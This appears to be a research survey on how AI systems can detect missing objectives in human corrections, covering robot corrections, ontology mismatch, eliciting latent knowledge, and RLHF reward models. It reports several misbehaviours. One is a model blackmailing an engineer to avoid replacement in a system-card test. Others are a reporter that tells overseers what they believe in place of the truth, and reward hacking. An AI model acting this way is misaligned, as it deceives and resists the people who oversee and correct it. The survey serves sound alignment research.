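Such a priority is easier to apply to an order than to a belief. The agent may be able to keep its probability for the catch-all below the threshold through the evidence it collects and the hypotheses it considers. It has less influence over whether a person has said "stop", although it could still avoid hearing the order. The designer could give staying within earshot the same strict priority, but the robot would then give up any number of trips for the slightest improvement in its chance of hearing an order, so it might stand beside the woman all day and never bring her the coffee.

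## Can unexplained corrections reveal that an AI's concepts differ from ours?

A catch-all hypothesis lets an agent conclude that its list of objectives is wrong, but not identify what is missing. Corrections could help if they revealed differences between the agent's concepts and those of the people correcting it. They can reveal only some of these differences, because the listed objectives still fit the corrections despite some of the most serious mismatches.

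### Three kinds of mismatch

In the earlier example, a woman wants a robot to keep a cup away from her body. The robot may have no feature for the distance to her, or it may have one that is supposed to measure that distance but actually measures the distance to her chair. Or it may not divide the room into people, chairs and cups at all. It might predict its camera images from thousands of learned variables, none of which stands for a person, so that "keep away from her" has no obvious translation into those variables.

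| Mismatch | Her pushes while she sits in her usual chair | Her pushes after she gets up | Effect of a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Fit badly | Fit badly, in a direction that depends on where she stands | One new feature explains them all |
| Feature tied to the wrong thing | Fit well | Fit badly | Tying the feature to her explains them all |
| Different description of the world | May fit well or badly | May fit well or badly | A repair that works in one room may fail in the next |

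The test by Lourenço and colleagues, which moves a feature along with its object, can help distinguish the first two rows. A robot that describes the world differently from us shows no distinctive pattern. If some of its variables happen to track the woman's position, her pushes may fit well. If they respond instead to furniture that people usually occupy, the robot behaves as if it had tied a feature to her chair.

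The best hint that a robot's concepts differ from ours is a series of repairs to its objective space that each work only in a narrow range of situations, though carelessly chosen features could produce the same pattern. Another hint is that the robot's possible objectives explain the corrections less well just after it updates its model of the world, even though the person correcting it behaves as before.

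### When an agent changes its description of the world

An update of this kind can leave a goal without a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. For each state in the new model, the translation gives a probability for each state in the old model, and the new state's value is the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities. A program finds the translation by searching for mappings in both directions that let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible.

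In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best translation from ten runs of the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which seems sensible.

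De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also uses no human input, so it cannot distinguish between two states that produce the same sensor readings and respond in the same way to every action, even if people value them very differently.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, poses the related problem of how to specify a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. The goal looks easy to define, since diamond consists of carbon atoms that are each bound to four others. A companion article, *ontology identification*, describes an agent that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When physicists discovered the nucleus, they could redefine carbon as an atom with six protons in its nucleus, but this agent cannot consider a universe where atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic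 computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that imaginary computer.

This agent's model still fits its observations, so a test of fit might never detect the failure, which is in the link between the model and the goal. Re-attaching a goal to a new description of the world is called utility rebinding, and *ontology identification* lists no candidate formula for it. Part of the problem is a question of values. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Similarly, knowing every fact about a chimpanzee's brain doesn't settle how much people should care about chimpanzees.

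The agent could ask its programmers, but if it has defined programmers as things made of indivisible atoms, it may no longer be able to find any once it learns that atoms can be divided. The same difficulty can arise long before the agent makes a discovery in physics, whenever it finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows.

Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering. A refined model distinguishes situations that the old model treated as the same. A goal splinters if it can be extended to the refined model in several natural ways that agree in the old situations but not in new ones. Suppose the robot's old model has a single location for "occupied chair" and its new model has separate locations for the woman and the chair. The old goal could become "keep away from the woman", "keep away from the chair" or any mixture of the two. These versions all agree while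 she is sitting. If she stands two metres from the chair, a path that passes 30 centimetres from her is terrible if the goal is to keep away from her, but fine if the goal is to keep away from the chair.

The robot can detect this disagreement before anyone pushes it, whereas its situational confidence falls only after a correction. Armstrong suggests that an agent should become cautious or ask for feedback when such a disagreement arises. The robot can notice the disagreement only if its new model distinguishes the woman from the chair.

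### A stand-in that fits every correction

People correct only the problems they notice. If two concepts agree in every case that people can judge, they predict the same corrections, so no measure of fit can distinguish them.

Suppose the woman wants the cup kept away from her on all sides but can't see behind her chair. The robot makes 100 trips and considers two objectives, "keep away from her" and "keep out of the space in front of her". It assumes she pushes with probability 0.95 if a trip violates her objective and with probability 0.05 if it doesn't.

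| Trips | What she does | Probability per trip under "keep away from her" | Probability per trip under "keep out of the space in front" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 far from her | Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30 close in front of her | Pushes the cup straight away | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 close behind her | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.95 |

All 30 pushes are efficient under both objectives, so β̂ is high and the robot has no sign of a problem. If it learns only from pushes, the two objectives remain tied. If it also learns from her silence, the last ten trips favour the wrong objective by a factor of 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion.

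A predictive check also favors the wrong objective, which predicts about 32 pushes in 100 trips, close to the 30 she made. The right objective predicts about 41. The robot therefore adopts the route behind her chair, which nobody has ever corrected, and the first sign of trouble may come when she pushes her chair back into a cup of hot coffee.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a similar case from a 2017 experiment, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be grasping it, so people rewarded the wrong behaviour. Their feedback was consistent with what they saw, and a learner that predicted it perfectly would have learned the objective "look as if you are grasping the ball".

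Agreement between two learners is also weak evidence that they share concepts. Armstrong points out that if every red object in training is a cube and every blue one is an egg, a classifier that uses only colour and one that uses only shape will agree every time, even though they use different features.

### Reporting the truth or predicting what people would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* examines this problem in an AI system that has information that the people judging it lack. Christiano and colleagues imagine a building whose machinery protects a diamond but is too complicated for people to operate. A model predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted videos. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video, the model must represent the tampering somewhere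 in its calculations. The researchers therefore want to train an additional component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

They can train it only on cases in which people know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the model's own description of the world and converts them into human terms.
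- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training. If a thief later fools the camera completely, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator even has an advantage, because it reproduces them. The objective that covered only the space in front of the woman had the same advantage.

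Situational confidence can fail to reveal that an agent's concepts differ from ours. An agent that learned to satisfy people's beliefs instead of their wishes could explain every correction they made, so its confidence would be as high as if it shared their concepts.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training favour the direct translator. One is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator must contain a whole model of how a person reasons. But the translation may get longer as the AI's description of the world diverges from ours, until simulating a person is simpler, so the penalty could fail where the mismatch is greatest.

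Another idea is to compare a reporter's answers across similar situations. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people could see it would give suspiciously different answers about two nearly identical break-ins. But a sufficiently capable reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent.

These worst-case arguments show that the training methods offer no guarantee, but not that training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues leave open which reporter training would produce. They are also unsure how much of the remaining problem comes from differences in concepts, and mention both 50% and 5% as possibilities.

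The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal based on pairs of situations with identical videos. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. But answers that differ aren't necessarily right, because they could depend on an irrelevant detail of the model's calculations. The organisation's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* also aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. Both approaches need information from inside the model, which people's corrections don't contain.

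The forum discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* asks whether a finite set of answers to simple factual questions could ever be enough to translate correctly between an AI's concepts and ours. If a correct translation depends on human values and the answers contain no information about them, that information has to come from somewhere else. One participant replies that it comes from assuming that a true boundary exists. The designer then has to justify that assumption, much like the earlier assumptions about human rationality.

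### Modelling what people believe

Lang and Forré propose to treat feedback as information about what people believe happened. In their model, a behaviour ξ contains each feature i to a degree fᵢ(ξ), and the person gives that feature a weight Rᵢ. The true value of the behaviour is

G(ξ) = Σ Rᵢ fᵢ(ξ)

The person can't always tell which features are present. After an observation o, she believes that feature i is present to a degree bᵢ(o), and her feedback is

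F(o) = Σ Rᵢ bᵢ(o)

In the simplest version, the learner knows f, b and the woman's feedback, and has to infer the weights. Suppose she gives a weight of −5 to both closeness in front of her and closeness behind her. The pairs in the table list these two features in that order.

| Trip | True features | Features she believes are present | Her feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close in front | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −5 |
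| Close behind, unseen | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Close in front and behind, seen in a mirror | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −10 |

After the first two trips, the learner knows that the weight on closeness in front is −5. The weight on closeness behind could be anything, even +5, because it has had no effect on her feedback. After the trip with the mirror, the only weight on closeness behind that fits her feedback is −5. The learner can now work out that the unseen trip was also worth −5, although she gave it 0.

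Lang and Forré prove the general result that the remaining ambiguity consists of the differences in value that come from changing the weights without changing any of the feedback. It disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the person believed were present in the cases she judged. This condition doesn't require her to understand every case, but she must sometimes notice each kind of problem that can occur.

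In their example, a reviewer overlooks a security vulnerability in a piece of code, so an objective that rewards vulnerabilities fits all the feedback. Adding a second piece of code in which the reviewer does notice a vulnerability resolves the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misjudges the first.

Prior knowledge can replace some of this evidence. If the designer knows that the woman dislikes closeness equally on all sides, the first trip is enough. Lang and Forré show the same effect in a small grid world, where they assume that people don't care about the scene's orientation.

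The method depends on the robot knowing what she can and can't see. If it wrongly believed she could see behind her chair, it would conclude from her 0 that she doesn't mind the cup there. Nothing in her feedback on the first two trips would contradict this.

Lang and Forré recognise that no one has an exact list of a person's features and beliefs. They prove that a substitute is enough if a linear function translates its features into the person's, and its beliefs into hers, and if the substitute leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal variables of a capable general-purpose AI model, because other researchers have found that such models represent many human concepts linearly. The substitute must also share people's blind spots. They consider this the most speculative part of their proposal, and suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator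 or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

The proposal therefore assumes that a simple translation exists between the AI's concepts and ours. Christiano and colleagues worry about messy mismatches, for which there might not be one.

### Comparing the two sets of concepts

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, define alignment in terms of such a translation. Let φ_R be the robot's representation of a situation and φ_H the person's. Their measure is

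ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − c · dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over possible situations. The first term measures how closely the best linear transformation F recovers the person's representation from the robot's. The second penalises a robot for tracking more quantities than it needs, since irrelevant ones can lead to accidental correlations.

By this measure, a robot can describe the world differently from a person and still be well aligned. Suppose the person thinks of a push as how far the cup moves down and how far it moves sideways, while the robot tracks only the sum and difference of those distances. Half the sum of the robot's two numbers gives the downward movement, and half their difference gives the sideways movement, so the robot's description translates exactly into the person's.

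The method for corrections would still raise an alarm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that λ = 1 and k = 2, and that she pushes straight down with a force of 4. Her push has a squared size of 16, while the smallest push that changes the robot's "sum" feature by the same amount goes 2 down and 2 sideways and has a squared size of 8. The wasted effort is 8, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × 8) = 0.125. The "difference" feature gives the same value. If the robot had a feature for height, the same push would have wasted no effort.

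A low β̂ can therefore occur even when the robot has the same information as the person and only divides it up differently. If the human model is correct, a low β̂ shows that no single robot feature explains the push, but it doesn't show which concept the person had in mind.

Calculating ψ would distinguish this case from a missing feature, but it requires data on the person's own representation, such as her ratings of how close the cup feels in many situations. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structured representations improve alignment but always require more human effort. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses people's preferences to align what a robot extracts from camera images, to try to reduce that effort. But people can express preferences, like corrections, only about differences they notice.

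Even direct labels for a concept can mislead. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tests simple classifiers trained to find a human concept in a neural network's internal activity. The classifiers were often highly accurate while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept. Similarly, a robot that learned "closeness to a person" from ratings by seated people could match those ratings by measuring the distance to their chairs.

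Spoken or written corrections can provide some of the information that a push lacks. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses language models to edit a robot's features in response to such corrections. It covers features that are missing, irrelevant or at the wrong level of abstraction. "You're too close to me" identifies the relevant feature far more directly than a sideways push does. But it helps only if the robot takes "me" to mean the woman rather than her chair, and until she gets up, her corrections can't show which meaning the robot has learned.

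## Can the idea be applied to language models?

The usual method for training language models on human feedback relies on the same kind of human model as the robot arm does, so a developer could estimate β for a language model too. But the networks that learn people's preferences are so flexible that they can fit almost any single correction, even when the real reason for it isn't among their inputs.

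In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to score the chosen answers higher, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to people's choices:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

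Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula is the noisily rational model for a choice between two options. If A scores 1 point higher than B, people choose A 73% of the time at β = 1, about 52% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 5.

| Robot arm | Language model |
|---|---|
| Objective space: all choices of weights on the listed features | All scoring rules that the reward model's network can represent |
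| Correction: a push | A preference label, or a user's objection in a conversation |
| β, which the robot estimates from wasted effort | β, which developers usually fix in advance |
| Missing feature: the woman's distance from the cup | Something that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive or can't represent |

The formula for β̂ has no direct counterpart for language models. A push has a strength and a direction, so the robot can compare it with the smallest push that would have had the same effect. A preference label only records which answer the person chose, so it doesn't allow that comparison.

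Response times could supply some of the missing information. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The result may not carry over to judging a language model's answers, which is much more complex than judging bars.

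Another problem is that a reward model's scores have no fixed scale. By contrast, the robot's weight vector has a fixed length, which makes β comparable across objectives. A developer can learn something from a reward model's β only by holding the scores fixed or by comparing β between groups of labels.

### Why a single label almost always fits

Suppose a user has answers read aloud to her and prefers plain sentences to tables. The reward model receives the prompt and the two answers, but not the fact that she is listening, and it scores the table 2 points higher. At β = 1, the probability that she chooses the plain answer is 12%, compared with 50% at β = 0. If she makes ten such choices and the scores stay fixed, those choices are about 1.7 million times more likely at β = 0 than at β = 1. The robot gets the same warning from a push that none of its objectives explains.

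Training can remove the warning that the objective space is wrong. It adjusts the network's scores to make the observed choices more likely, and this can raise the score of plain answers in general, perhaps because they are shorter or sound friendlier. Her choices then look well explained, and people who read on a screen may also get fewer tables.

A misfit appears only when several labels constrain the same scores. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each answer must score 1 point above the next, and the formula predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time. If they actually split evenly between A and C, no set of scores fits all three results. But if every comparison involves two new answers, each score appears in only one comparison, and a large enough network can fit all the labels.

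The training process doesn't reveal a misfit either. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if no scores reproduce people's choices, standard training finds the scores that come closest. Training minimises the sum of the misfit and a constant that depends on how unpredictable people's choices are. Suppose the lowest value a developer can reach is 0.6 per comparison. The scores could be exactly right for people who choose the better answer 71% of the time, or people could be perfectly consistent and the scores could give their choices a probability of only about 55%.

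A developer therefore has to look for misfit in comparisons that the network wasn't trained on. A random tenth of the data isn't enough, because it has the same patterns as the rest. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) discusses reward models that exploit surface cues that predict the chosen answer in the training data. Those cues would also predict the chosen answer in a random sample of the same data. The test data need to come from other users, tasks and styles of answer, so that two explanations that agree on the training data can make different predictions.

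Xing ran a test that can reject a whole set of objectives. Using 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, Xing tested whether a single score per model could explain the votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops like the one with A, B and C accounted for 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008), so no set of scores explains the votes.

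However, the misfit was very small, at 0.0034 bits per vote, and counting ties as half a win weakened the result (p = 0.06). The votes also came from many people and prompts. If one model is better at code and another at poetry, pooling the votes could create loops even if people judge each prompt consistently. The test can therefore show that the scores are inadequate, but not why.

### Is it noise, disagreement or something missing?

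*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. Having answers read aloud is one example. The paper's own example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give information about it a low score, although it matters greatly to the students who need it.

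The reward model can fit these labels perfectly. If 80% of users prefer an answer without the grant, a score difference of 1.39 points reproduces that share. The reward model cannot represent that the answer's value depends on who is asking, but β does not reveal this because the model correctly predicts how often people choose each answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs of answers are compared equally often, the learned scores rank answers by their average share of wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer can therefore get the highest score even if it loses most of its comparisons with another answer. Suppose people compare each pair among three answers, A, B and C, 1,000 times. A beats B 525 times and C 525 times, while B beats C 622 times. A wins most of its comparisons with each of the others, but B gets the highest score because it has 1,097 wins in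 total and A has 1,050. Xing shows that this can happen when people notice some differences between answers much more easily than others.

Distributional preference learning, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the network learns a mean μ and a variance σ² for each answer, and the probability of choosing A over B is

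Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from the spread within each answer. A low r² suggests that something outside the input affects people's choices.

The test used a dataset in which some people chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both with no indication of which instruction each person had followed. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from mixed objectives in the first version and a single objective in the second, the method needs a baseline and has no universal threshold.

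The researchers also tested what a developer could do after such a warning. They collected prompts designed to trick a language model into harmful answers and checked how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label did so for 25.1% of the prompts. When the second version of their method judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the figure fell to 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was similar, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

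#### Three reasons for an even split

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat noise, disagreement between people and mixed objectives as forms of the same problem, so a low r² doesn't distinguish them. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) adds that their method doesn't keep track of which labels came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers can't separate noise, lasting disagreement and the absence of any preference. If half of all labels favour A, at least three situations are possible:

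| Situation | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers | People say "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference but answers erratically | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person a question twice helps reveal lasting disagreement between people, and a "no preference" option lets them say when they don't favor either answer. In simulations, only combining the two methods reliably showed whether a developer should average out the noise, adapt to individual users or ask for more information. Saravanan and colleagues haven't tested this with real people. Their guarantee also requires thousands of labels for every question, although the simulations needed far fewer.

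None of these methods detects a reason that all the labelers share. If every labeler listens to the answers read aloud and dislikes tables, the labelers will agree with each other and with their own earlier choices, and the r² can be high. The developer would see a problem only if the reward model predicted the labelers' choices badly, or if it was later used for people who read on a screen.

### Does the reward model know when it is unsure?

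Many developers of reward models estimate uncertainty by training several versions and measuring how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares two forms of this approach with two other methods. It uses training sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best, and results depended more on the size of the network and whether it had already learned to judge answers than on the method.

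These methods measure uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Five versions of a reward model may disagree about an unusual prompt because the training data didn't settle how to score it. But if none of them has the information that a user is listening, all five may score the table higher with little uncertainty. *RewardUQ* measures such errors as the share of test comparisons in which the ranges of the two scores don't overlap and the ranking is wrong. A high share would show that the uncertainty estimate misses many mistakes, but not whether a missing objective caused them.

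Uncertainty estimates still have other uses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that a calibrated estimate picked out the more reliable scores in three preference datasets.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces a reward's influence when several networks disagree about an action's value or people rate it inconsistently. In small grid worlds with simulated raters, the agent exploited a flawed reward up to 93.6% less often with this method. Singha assumes that a reward's possible error grows with uncertainty. A missing objective can break this assumption, because the networks and raters may all agree and still be wrong about what matters to a particular user.

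### Getting the human model right

In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, given shortly before joining Google DeepMind as director of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan argued that errors in the model of human behavior deserve much more attention. The assumption that people are noisily rational is useful but wrong. Even a small error in the wrong place can make the learned reward catastrophically bad, and Skalse and Abate prove this for a wide range of reward functions.

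Dragan also described a more hopeful result, in which a better human model guarantees a better reward model under one condition. The logarithm of the probability of a person's behaviour must be a concave function of the reward's parameters, so that it has no separate peaks. Dragan thinks this is probably not quite true of people. The Bradley–Terry formula satisfies the condition if the score is a weighted sum of known features, but not necessarily if a neural network calculates it.

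Later work supports the concern. Xing multiplies each score difference by a β that depends on how easily people notice the difference. A difference of 10 points with a β of 0.1 produces the same choices as a difference of 1 point with a β of 1, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a flaw is important but often overlooked or minor but easy to see. For example, people might split almost evenly between two pieces of code because few of them notice that one has a security hole. If β is halved, it takes about four times as many labels to learn which answer is better.

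*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels don't reflect any preference, because people come up with an answer only when asked. A low β for such a label would be correct, but asking the person for the missing reason would be pointless because there isn't one.

Dragan hoped that large AI models could help to model people. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use one in this way, and their method is the closest match to the damped update for physical corrections. A language model estimates the probability D that a known cognitive bias affected a person's choice, and the label gets its own β:

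β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

The threshold t determines when β starts to fall, and k determines how steeply. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02.

Horter and colleagues built training sets in which the biased answer was preferred three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and their performance on unrelated tasks didn't fall. The labels came from datasets that had known correct answers and were designed to provoke biases, so the study didn't test preferences that only look irrational.

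The method detects human error and assumes that the reward model can learn the person's real preference. If the language model is given only the two answers, it might classify the listener's dislike of a well-organised table as bias. Her labels would then get very little weight. This would keep the reward model from wrongly generalising her dislike to other users, but it would also remove the evidence that something is missing.

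### Finding and repairing what is missing

A preference label doesn't show which aspect of an answer decided the choice, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out. One remedy is to look for patterns across many labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of choices into written principles that people can inspect for unwanted biases.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, search for features that nobody specified beforehand. Their method has three steps:

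1. A small network learns to describe the difference between two answers using about four of 32 possible features.
2. A language model looks at examples of each feature and describes it in words, and a second check removes descriptions that don't match the data.
3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature affects people's choices, after accounting for length.

On seven datasets, these features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. About 60% of the explanations people wrote for their own choices matched at least one of the four features active in the comparison, while 33% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features.

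The method also found preferences that a developer might not want. Chatbot Arena users were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that refused a request, even though some of those requests were harmful. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety on a standard test improved by 37% with no loss in general performance.

This method comes closest, of those described here, to finding a missing feature. In the Chatbot Arena data, for example, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. A developer who saw this could ask whether it holds for people who listen to answers. But the data would reveal listeners' preference only if it included enough of their choices and identified which choices were theirs. The method also can't measure a preference for something that never differs between the two answers. If both are always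 in English, the labels contain no information about which language people want.

#### Repairing a reward with conflicting preferences

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward, which can be flawed. In a traffic task, for example, rewarding a high average speed can lead cars to block motorway entrances. An agent first learns to maximise the flawed reward. People then compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference system, and a neural network learns the correction from their choices.

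The method separates comparisons in which the original reward ranks movements as people do from those in which it doesn't. Suppose the original reward gives one movement 10 points and another 6, but a person prefers the second. At β = 1, the probability of this choice is 1.8%. The correction could raise the second movement's reward or lower the first's. The method favours lowering the first, because flawed rewards usually score bad behaviour too highly. Subtracting 6 points from the first movement raises the probability of the person's choice to 88%. The method keeps the correction close to zero for movements that the original reward already ranked correctly.

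In simulations of several control tasks, the method matched or outperformed alternatives and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. It treats conflicts as evidence that the reward is wrong, whereas the method by Xie and colleagues allows for some answers being wrong. Treating conflicts this way worked because the simulated preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula with a known true reward. With real people, some conflicts would come from bias or inattention, and the correction could build these into the reward. The correction also depends only on what the agent can observe, so it couldn't make the reward account for a listener the agent doesn't know about.

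*Patterning in Practice* applies a related repair to language models. It gives each training pair a weight chosen to reduce the reward model's reliance on surface cues, then retrains the model on the reweighted data. Someone first has to decide which cues are undesirable, so the method is useful after a developer has found a problem, but it doesn't detect the problem itself.

### How developers make models accept correction

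A model that has finished training can still receive corrections, such as a user's objection or an order to stop. Developers publish rules for how their models should respond to these corrections and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with the company's own rules above instructions from businesses and users. The 2025 versions of the Spec forbid models from adopting goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

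In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including efforts to stop or retrain them. They may object openly but shouldn't resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even if a model is confident in its own judgement. This deference is a trained disposition, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants. Trained deference also avoids the problem of fully updated deference, provided the training works.

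Training doesn't always work. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a fictional scenario in which the model learned from emails that it would be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model had few options other than blackmail, which it attempted in 84% of trials, even when the emails suggested that its replacement shared its values.

Models do infer what users want. Under the Model Spec, they should consider the purpose behind a request, ask about important ambiguities and mention concerns if an instruction seems to conflict with the user's goals. A model can reply, "You asked for a summary, but this change makes it longer. Is that what you want?" This resembles the robot's request for an explanation, but it depends on the model's judgement in the conversation. Neither company's rules require measuring how well the model's understanding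 explains the user's objections. A model that completely misunderstands the user may not notice a conflict, so it may not ask.

### What an experiment would have to measure

To test situational confidence in a language model, researchers would need to know the real reason for each objection. They could recruit some people who listen to answers and others who read them, then train two reward models on the same choices. Only one model would receive a note about how each person uses the answers, so only that model would have the information that explains the objections. Bobu and colleagues created a similar contrast in their recordings by withholding a feature from their robot.

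The data should also include random mistakes, known biases and lasting differences in taste, because a detector that reacted to all of these would be of little use. Participants should answer some questions twice and be able to say "no preference". The strongest evidence of a missing objective would be a group of comparisons on which similar people agree with each other and with their own earlier answers, but which the reward model still predicts badly after training on more examples. The researchers should also test the detector on kinds of hidden reason that they didn't use to calibrate it.

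False alarms matter more for a language model than for a robot arm because a language model receives so many more objections. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 objections have a reason that the model can't represent. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms would be correct. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, researchers would need about 9,500 explained objections, far more than any of the robot studies collected.

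The experiment should also test whether the detector's alarms help the language model decide when to ask a question. One version of the model could ask whenever the detector raises an alarm, a second could ask equally often but at random, and a third could never ask. If the detector is useful, the first version should discover the hidden reason more often than the second, and its later answers should improve for listeners without getting worse for readers.

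Orders to stop need a separate test. Some should be given for reasons the model can represent, some for reasons it can't, and some by mistake. Researchers could then check whether an alarm from the detector makes the model more likely to ask for guidance or to dismiss the order as human error. They should run the same test on a model with the usual training but no detector, since that training may already make it stop in all three cases.
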